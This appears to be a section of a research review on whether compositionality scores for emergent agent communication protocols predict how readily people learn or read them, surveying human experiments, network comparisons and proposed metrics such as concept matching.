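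So a middling score may predict little or no advantage in recalling familiar labels, but some advantage in producing new labels that other learners would also choose. But nobody in the experiment had to read another learner's new labels. If two people write *fuottoo* and *fuottee* for the same scene, their labels count as very similar even if each person would misread the other's.

### The same languages given to networks

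In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn*, Lukas Galke, Yoav Ram and Limor Raviv gave the same ten languages to GPT-3.5, a large language model, and to small recurrent networks that started with no knowledge of any language. Each GPT-3.5 prompt contained all 23 scenes with their labels, followed by a scene without a label. The researchers trained 100 recurrent networks on each language for 100 rounds, with tasks modelled on those in the human experiment.

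People and both kinds of network labelled new scenes more systematically in the more structured languages, and the networks' labels came closer to people's. For one new scene in a language of medium-high structure, a person, a recurrent network and GPT-3.5 all wrote *fas-a*. In a low-structure language, they wrote *kokoke*, *seefe* and *tik-tik* for the same scene. Wrong labels for familiar scenes were also closer to the right ones in more structured languages.

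The results for memory differ more. People got 33% of the familiar labels wrong, the recurrent networks 14% and GPT-3.5 7%. GPT-3.5 only had to copy the answer from its prompt, so its result shows little about learning. For the recurrent networks, the benefit of structure depended on how long they had trained. The table shows how much label similarity rose with each increase of about 0.28 in the structure score, one standard deviation among the ten languages. The figure for people comes from the straight part of their curve.

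| Learner | Gain in label similarity |
|---|---|
| People, after training | 0.09 |
| Recurrent networks, round 10 | 0.02 |
| Recurrent networks, round 40 | 0.09 |
| Recurrent networks, round 70 | 0.02 |
| Recurrent networks, round 100 | 0.005 |

After 40 rounds, the networks matched people closely. By round 100, they had memorised nearly everything, and structure hardly affected their recall. If researchers used networks like these to predict how well people will remember a protocol, their predictions would depend on when they stopped training. The effect of structure on new scenes, however, grew stronger with training.

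Networks and people may also differ in how well they learn languages in the middle of the scale. Galke and colleagues report that languages of low-to-medium and medium structure often had an advantage early in the networks' training. They suggest this was because these languages leave out some distinctions. One of them has a marker for diagonal movement but doesn't show which diagonal. People had the most trouble recalling languages in this part of the scale. The comparison is imperfect because the networks' advantage was in label similarity, while the clear dip in people was in exact recall. The statistical models for the networks were also linear in the structure score, so they couldn't detect a dip. Still, a researcher who had only the network results would have had no reason to expect the dip in people.

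The difference may be partly due to the input. People watched moving shapes with distracting fill patterns and had to work out which features the labels described. The recurrent networks received only the shape and direction, already separated and coded as six numbers. The researchers chose these formats to give each learner the input it could process most easily. But people reading an unfamiliar protocol also have to work out what its messages describe.

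### Other experiments with people

*Systematic languages are easier to learn* (2025) reports a similar experiment that supports a simpler relationship. In 2011, 80 native English speakers learned miniature languages that ranged from fully random to fully systematic. In some languages, all the items were equally frequent, and in others a few were much more frequent than the rest. The average error in reproducing a language fell as its systematicity rose.

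The learners also made their language more regular, but only if it was already highly regular. This suggests a threshold, different in kind from the dip, below which a language has too few patterns to prompt people to add more. The study's title is perhaps broader than its evidence, because the languages were again small and artificial, but the study adds a second group of adults with a different native language.

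Aleksandrs Berdicevskis found no link in a 2012 experiment, whose data were published as Berdicevskis (2014). In it, 48 Russian-speaking secondary school students learned an "alien" language in pairs. The language described 24 pictures, which combined four shapes, two colours and three backgrounds. After training, one partner wrote the name of a picture on a card and the other drew what it seemed to mean. If the drawing matched the picture, the name became part of the language that the next pair learned, up to a limit of 12 names. Three of the six chains of pairs died out at once because the first pair succeeded with only one picture. The other three lasted for seven generations.

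According to Raviv and colleagues, the languages in these chains became more compositional, but the students didn't reproduce them more accurately. How accurately students learned a language also didn't correlate with how compositional it was.

This is a weak counterexample. The surviving chains contain only 21 pairs of learners, and each language descends from the one before. Even if the 21 results were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level. The languages also had only 2 to 12 names. People can memorise that many arbitrary words without much trouble, so structure could not have helped much. The result fits the idea that structure matters more as the number of meanings grows.

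In 2024, Imme Lammertink and co-workers, including Raviv and de Heer Kloots, presented a study of children and adults. They planned to test 105 children aged 8 to 11 and 105 adults, all native speakers of Dutch, on shorter versions of three of the ten languages. In each version, participants learn from 12 labelled scenes and are tested on generalization with 6 new ones. Preliminary results from 36 children and 46 adults suggest that both groups learn and generalize better when the language is more structured, and that adults do better overall. The team also measures working memory and attention, because people with a good memory may benefit less from regularity.

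This study can't show whether the dip is real. Its three languages have structure scores of 0.86, 0.67 and 0.36, and adults' exact recall in the 2021 study was lowest at 0.36. Without lower scores, a U-shaped relationship would look like a steady rise. The researchers describe the language with a score of 0.36 as unstructured, whereas the 2021 study placed that value in the medium range. With only 12 scenes, a few chance resemblances between labels can shift the correlation considerably, so languages with the same score can differ in how structured they are, even within this line of research.

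### Applying the curve to machine protocols

Many machine protocols seem to score in the range where people gained little from structure. For instance, among the agents that Chaabouni and colleagues trained in a world of 10,000 inputs, the protocols that handled new combinations almost perfectly had topographic similarities between 0.11 and 0.64. All of these would lie below the point on the exact-recall curve where structure starts to help, but there are several reasons not to read the curve that way.

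First, the two scores are computed differently. Studies of agents usually count how many attributes differ, while the structure score also takes into account how far apart two directions are. Suppose a language has four words for shapes and eight unrelated words for evenly spaced directions, and always combines them in the same order. Its topographic similarity is 1 with the distance commonly used for agents but only 0.83 with the one used for people, because neighbouring directions have labels as different as those for opposite ones. A reader needs the same 12 dictionary entries in either case. The structure score also divides the distance between labels by their length, which studies of agents often don't do.

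The result may also depend on the size of the world. People could do reasonably well in the languages without structure because 23 labels are few enough to memorise. Nobody could memorise 10,000, so in a world of that size people would probably do worse in those languages, and even a partial regularity might help. If so, the dip in the curve would be specific to small vocabularies, and the score would be a better guide in large worlds than this experiment suggests.

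However, people had invented all ten languages, using a set of ten consonants, five vowels and a hyphen, and had already used them to communicate. The structured ones consist of a stem and an ending, often separated by a hyphen, as Dutch or English speakers might expect. Their high scores therefore coincide with other features that suit human learners. The experiment includes no high-scoring language with a layout people would find strange, such as the interleaved words that made no difference to the networks of Gilberti and colleagues. Machines can produce such languages, and for them a score of 0.8 may be a much weaker sign of learnability than it was here.

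## Whether any score has been checked on people reading machine codes

In 2021 Perkins built regular languages structured in ways that people would find strange and tested them on both networks and people, to explain why networks' protocols often generalize well but get low compositionality scores. Perkins hypothesized that the scores detect only the kinds of structure that people can use, while networks can use other kinds too. If so, the scores would be a poor guide to what networks can learn but a good guide to what people can read. The results support the claim about networks better than the claim about people.

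### Six versions of one language

Perkins starts from a plain language, which has a fixed word for each value of each attribute and joins the words in a fixed order. Perkins makes four of the other languages by changing the plain language's finished messages according to a rule. The messages in the table all describe the same object, which has three attributes, so the plain message has three words, *dad*, *acb* and *cca*.

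| Language | Message | How Perkins makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | dadacbcca | Joins the three words |
| Permuted | aacdcdacb | Rearranges the letters, in the same way for every message |
| Shuffled | ccadadacb | Keeps the words whole, but the value of the last attribute decides their order |
| Rotated | ddccabdbb | Replaces each letter with a running total of the letters so far |
| Projected | bdbcabaad | Mixes all the letters through a random table of numbers |
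| Holistic | beaadaeba | Gives each object a random string |

For the rotated language, the letters *a* to *d* stand for the numbers 0 to 3, and counting starts again at 0 after 3. The plain message is 3, 0, 3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0. Its running totals are 3, 3, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 1, which spell *ddccabdbb*. Anyone who knows the rule can undo it by subtraction. But changing the first word from *dad* to *ddb* would change two letters of the plain message and eight of the nine letters of the rotated one.

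In the projected language, every letter depends on the whole of the original message. Perkins knows of nothing in human language that resembles projection or rotation. Shuffling has a parallel in French, where the position of some adjectives depends on the word. *Neuve* follows its noun and *nouvelle* comes before it, though both mean "new".

Perkins computed topsim, posdis, bosdis, tree reconstruction error and the shortcut version of residual entropy for a larger world, with five attributes of ten values each and messages of 20 letters. Of the six languages, only the plain and permuted ones scored as compositional. The permuted language does well because these scores don't depend on whether the letters of a word are next to each other.

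### How fast networks learned them

Perkins trained senders to write each language and counted the steps they needed to get 80% of the letters right. The table gives these as multiples of the steps for the plain language. Training stopped at 20 times. (A transformer is the design behind large language models.)

| Sender | Permuted | Shuffled | Projected | Rotated | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
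| Feed-forward, two layers | 1.0 | 7 | 2.1 | over 20 | over 20 |
| LSTM, one layer | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7 | over 20 |
| LSTM, two layers | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 | over 20 |
| Transformer, one layer | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 | over 20 |

The projected language scores low, but every sender learned it, taking two or three times as long as with the plain language. None came close to learning the holistic language in the time allowed. So the networks were using a structure that the scores don't measure. However, these results are for training examples and don't show how the senders would describe new objects.

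Perkins also describes the shuffled language as one that people can understand and networks cannot. The claim about networks holds, at most, for the feed-forward senders, because the LSTMs and the transformer learned the shuffled language faster than the projected one.

Receivers learned the shuffled language more easily than the projected or holistic ones. Perkins trained eight receiver designs on the plain language until they were 95% accurate, then trained them for the same number of steps on each of the other languages. With the most direct form of training, they reached 82% to 97% on the shuffled language, 52% to 77% on the projected one, and about 10% on the holistic one, which is no better than guessing.

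### Secret Spy Codes

Perkins tested people with an online game called Secret Spy Codes, in which they typed the codes for coloured shapes. He recruited the players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. One version had five colours and five shapes, and its words were English abbreviations such as *grn* and *tri*. The other had three colours and three shapes, and its words were random two-letter strings made from four letters.

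Each game used one language and lasted 50 rounds. Players could look up the code for any object except three combinations that Perkins withheld, so only those three tested whether they had understood the system. For example, someone might see a red circle and a blue triangle, and then have to write the code for a red triangle. Perkins left out the results of anyone who scored 50 points or less, to exclude people who typed the same answer every time, which left 173 results. The table shows the share of withheld combinations that players got right, with the number of players in brackets. There was no holistic version.

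| Language | Scores in the larger world | English abbreviations | Unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | High | 0.6 ± 0.2 (15) | 0.2 ± 0.1 (18) |
| Permuted | High | 0.2 ± 0.2 (18) | 0.04 ± 0.05 (17) |
| Shuffled | Low | 0.7 ± 0.2 (17) | 0.06 ± 0.06 (17) |
| Rotated | Low | 0.02 ± 0.03 (21) | 0.04 ± 0.07 (18) |
| Projected | Low | 0.04 ± 0.08 (17) | 0.02 ± 0.04 (15) |

With English abbreviations, the scores failed to predict how well people performed. The permuted language scored high, but people got only a fifth of the withheld combinations right. The shuffled language scored low, but people did at least as well with it as with the plain language.

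In the plain language, a red circle is *redcir*. A shuffled language might put the shape first for triangles, making a red triangle *trired*, which an English speaker can still read at a glance. A permuted language might turn *redcir* into *crreid* and *redtri* into *trierd*. The letters of "red" are in the second, fourth and sixth places in both words, but few people would think to look there. Players of the permuted version took about 30 minutes on average, twice as long as players of the plain one.

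### How much the game can show

The scores in the table are for five-word messages, while players saw two-word messages. Five words can be ordered in 120 ways but two words in only two, so shuffling does much less damage in the game.

For a rough estimate, suppose that the distance between messages is the number of places where their letters differ, and that no two words share a letter in the same place. Topsim for the English version is then 1 for the plain and permuted languages, between about 0.8 and 1 for the shuffled one (depending on how many shapes reverse the order), and about 0.6 for the rotated one. On these figures, the shuffled language scores fairly high, so it is weak evidence that people can read low-scoring languages. The permuted language is still a clear failure for the score, because it ties with the plain language even though people did far worse on it.

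A bigger problem is that the codes contain English abbreviations, and permuting the letters destroys them. The difference between 0.6 and 0.2 may therefore reflect how easily people recognise English words rather than how they learn an unknown code, and agent-invented protocols contain no English words.

The version with unfamiliar words is closer to that situation, but it was so hard that its results can't be used to rank most of the languages. Even with the plain language, people got only a fifth of the withheld combinations right. This probably has more to do with the game than with human ability, since the people whom Raviv and colleagues trained for longer did generalize with invented words. The game began with two combinations and added one every eight rounds, so players who left the settings alone would have practised on only about seven by the end. The plain language still did better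 than the permuted one (0.2 against 0.04), which is weak evidence that people find a word easier to learn when its letters are kept together, even if the word means nothing to them.

Perkins built all these languages by hand and withheld only three combinations per game, so the experiment can't show how often agents invent languages like these, or how well scores and readability agree across the protocols agents invent. It does prove, by counterexample, that a high score doesn't guarantee a readable language.

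Perkins also looked for a network whose preferences are closer to people's, which could stand in for human readers. The best design has one part that produces words and another that spells them out. It took 1.27 times as long to learn the shuffled language as the plain one, compared with 1.8 times for an LSTM in the same comparison. But its relative times were also lower than the LSTM's for two languages that people could not make sense of, at 1.67 instead of 2.4 for the projected language and 4.5 instead of 6.3 for the rotated one. The new design is better at unusual structure in general, which doesn't show that its preferences are closer to people's.

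### Guessing what agents' symbols mean

People have also tried to interpret symbols that agents chose themselves. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes an early test. The agents used a single symbol to tell two photographs apart, and an online experiment examined whether people could partly interpret the agents' choice of symbols. A one-symbol message has no parts, so the test can't relate compositionality to what people understood. The researchers did measure how well the symbols matched categories such as mammals and weapons. In the best case, 46% of objects belonged to the main category for their symbol, compared with 19% under random assignment.

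Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, point out that people in that experiment were interpreting symbols with English labels, such as a symbol for "dolphin" that referred to a photograph of water. They removed the labels. Their agents communicated about small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, using symbols that were points on a plane, so a whole code could be drawn as a map. Noise sometimes made one point look like another. The agents lost a quarter of their reward for confusing two animals and all of it for confusing an animal with a vehicle, so the reward favored putting similar things close together.

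Participants saw the map with eight points labelled in English and a ninth unlabelled, and chose which of two photographs, an animal or a vehicle, the ninth point stood for. The researchers tested five codes from separate training runs, with about 300 answers for each. People chose correctly 49%, 70%, 74%, 76% and 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a map made from a language model's representations of the English class names, they were right 66% of the time.

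The code at 49% came from agents that had never learned the game well and had failed to separate animals from vehicles. A topographic score would probably have ranked it last, but Tucker and colleagues didn't relate any such score to people's answers. With five codes, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also helped the agents by training the sender to use a different symbol for each class. The agents invented the layout of the map themselves, and to read it, people only had to notice whether the new point was nearer the animals or the vehicles.

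### Finding a lost child

*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), from a related team, comes closest to a direct check. It had people and agents play a search game on a 9 × 9 grid. A lost child sends the parent one symbol, and the parent, who can see only nearby squares, has 20 steps to find the child.

Karten and colleagues compared two codes. In one, the symbols were again points in a space. The agents used nine of them, each for a different patch of the grid, and nearby points tended to stand for nearby patches. The distance between two symbols accounted for about half of the variation in the distance between the places they stood for, a correlation of about 0.7. This is nearly the same calculation as topographic similarity, though the researchers don't call it that. In the other code, all the symbols were equally different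 from one another, so the distances carried no information.

Of the 106 people who signed up, 76 completed the experiment properly. Each used one of the codes for 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, without being told what the symbols meant. The symbols appeared on screen as numbered dots, arranged the same way for both groups, but for the second code the researchers assigned the symbols to the dots at random for each person.

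| Role | Code with informative distances | Code without |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 12.74 steps | 13.64 steps |
| Person sends, agent searches | 13.09 steps | 14.54 steps |
| Agent sends, person searches | about 12.4 steps | about 12.7 steps |

(The figures in the last row follow from the other two.) The informative code gave people a statistically significant advantage in writing. They also sped up at choosing symbols much more over the course of the game than people with the other code did. But the informative code made no significant difference when people had to read.

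Karten and colleagues suggest that when a message is misleading, an agent relies on it, while a person who finds nothing keeps exploring. If so, the number of steps is an insensitive measure of how well people understand the messages, because they can make up for a misunderstanding by looking around. Asking people to point to the patch before moving would have been a more sensitive test.

This experiment compares a score with human performance on codes that agents invented, and the two agree for one of the two skills. But two codes can't establish a correlation, especially when one has a clear pattern and the other has none. Each message is also a single symbol. Distances between symbols can match distances on the grid even though no symbol has parts, so the experiment tests whether that match helps people but doesn't test compositionality.

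In a second experiment, 126 people drove a car across a junction among cars controlled by agents. They succeeded in 79% to 80% of rounds when the agents sent messages sparingly and in 75% when the agents sent them all the time. Software translated the messages into warning signs on a map, so nobody had to read the code.

### Sharing a language with a language model

*Shaping Shared Languages* relates topographic similarity to human performance across many languages. Its 45 participants first learned random labels, such as *watopo* and *pikuku*, for 15 of 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and amount. They then played a guessing game in which partners took turns naming a picture for the other to pick out. Thirty people played with each other, and 15 played with the language model Llama 3 70B, which they had been told was human. The researchers compared both groups with 15 pairs of language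 models.

The players soon replaced most of the labels. Pairs of people guessed right 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the fourth, and the mixed pairs averaged 66%. In all three groups, pairs whose labels had a higher topsim communicated better. A model based on topsim and the type of pair accounted for 58% of the variation in success. The degree of synonymy, homonymy or free word order had no detectable effect, perhaps because players only had to choose from a short line-up, which can make an ambiguous label's meaning clear.

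This is encouraging for topsim, but it doesn't show that the score predicts how well people read a machine's protocol. The people helped change the labels during the game. Partners who understand each other well may find it easier to build a regular language, so success could lead to structure as well as result from it. In the mixed pairs, the success rate also combines rounds in which the person read the model's labels with rounds in which the model read the person's.

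The languages that the models developed among themselves would be better material. They varied less than people's and reused labels for different pictures more often, with 62% of labels unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people. Teaching those finished languages to new participants would show whether people can read them, and whether the ones with a higher topsim are easier.

Some of the human players showed how many shapes there were by repeating a label, so that *pufepufe* meant two green shapes. This is awkward for any compositionality score. The researchers call the repetition arguably not compositional, because it doesn't extend to large numbers, but a newcomer would probably understand it sooner than a separate word for "two".

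### Researchers as the only readers

In most studies, the only people who try to read a protocol are the researchers who produced it. When Chaabouni and colleagues call a code inscrutable, they mean that a few experts with full access to the data could not work out its rule. This is useful evidence about one code, but the researchers know what they hope to find, and nobody knows whether other readers would agree with them. In 2017, Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov also relied on their own inspection, looking at which photographs received messages with the same opening symbols.

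A person's reading of a machine protocol can fit most of the photographs and still be wrong about what the agents are communicating. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni concluded that protocols with only two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. Two years later, Bouchacourt and Baroni found that agents of this type could communicate about random noise. Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, notes from their results that two avocados that look alike to people could be as different as possible to the agents. Researchers therefore have to test a reading on inputs, such as noise, where it and its rivals lead to different predictions.

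### A score that comes with a dictionary

Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, object that scores meant to describe an opaque protocol are opaque themselves. Their method produces a dictionary of the agents' words as well as a score. It counts how often each word occurs in messages about each concept, such as red or triangle. It then pairs words with concepts, one to one, so that the pairs cover as many of these occurrences as possible. The score is the number of occurrences covered, divided by the most a perfect code could achieve.

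In Language 2, the messages for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. The letter *a* occurs twice with red, once with circle and once with square, so it is matched with red. Matching the other three letters in the same way gives a score of 1. Language 3 (*ac, da, cb, bd*) also scores 1, because the order of the letters doesn't matter. Language 1 (*aa, ab, ba, bb*) has only two letters for four concepts, so two concepts have no word and the score is 0.5. It would be 1 if the method treated *a* in first place and *a* in second place as different words. Language 4 (*aa, bb, ab, ba*) also scores 0.5, although it is harder to read than Language 1.

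The method also shows a protocol's flaws by listing ambiguous words, surplus words and concepts that have no word. In one example with 17 concepts, the agents used 11 words, and the method matched 10 of them to one concept each. A reader would know from the start which seven concepts the dictionary lacks.

The matching score's results differ sharply from topsim's. Carmeli and colleagues trained agents in a world of 50 concepts with two types of channel. When messages had to convey one concept at a time, the agents with the first channel used 18 words, and their protocol had a topsim of 0.45 and a matching score of 0.38. The agents with the second channel used 50 words, and their protocol had a topsim of 0.07 and a matching score of 0.73. Anyone who had to read one of these protocols with a dictionary would surely prefer the second. Over all eight protocols in the main comparison, the correlation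 between topsim and the matching score is about −0.1. The sample is small and mixes two different worlds, but the two scores clearly can't both be good guides to readability here.

A matching score is closer to what a reader needs, because it measures how much a word-for-word dictionary would help them understand the messages. It doesn't test whether people can use that dictionary. Like most of the other scores, it depends on a list of the right concepts. Its one-to-one rule also counts every synonym as a fault, though a person could learn both words. Carmeli and colleagues compare the method with other scores and with the agents' success, but not with people's success.

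Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, trained agents in two stages. The agents first learned a word for each concept from groups of images that shared only that concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. They then combined these words to describe new images. On some sets of images, their accuracy and compositionality scores were perfect. If a perfect score means that people can read a protocol, these should be among the easiest machine codes to read, and a small experiment could test whether they are.

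### No direct validation so far

Two topic searches of arXiv found no study that computes a compositionality score for a range of machine-invented protocols and correlates it with how well people learn or read them. The searches did not cover psychology or medical databases, so such a study may exist there.

The lack of such a check on people fits a wider pattern. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* finds that the field has many measures of particular properties, such as compositionality, but hardly any of a language's overall quality. Without an agreed measure of quality, researchers could check the scores only against other scores and the performance of networks.

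For a first check, Tucker and colleagues already have human accuracy for five codes, and would only need to compute how well distances on each map match similarities between the classes. Five codes are too few for a firm conclusion, but retraining the agents takes about four minutes per code, and participants were paid three cents per answer. Paying for 300 answers on each of 50 codes would cost about $450. Testing compositionality would require extending the design to messages of several symbols.
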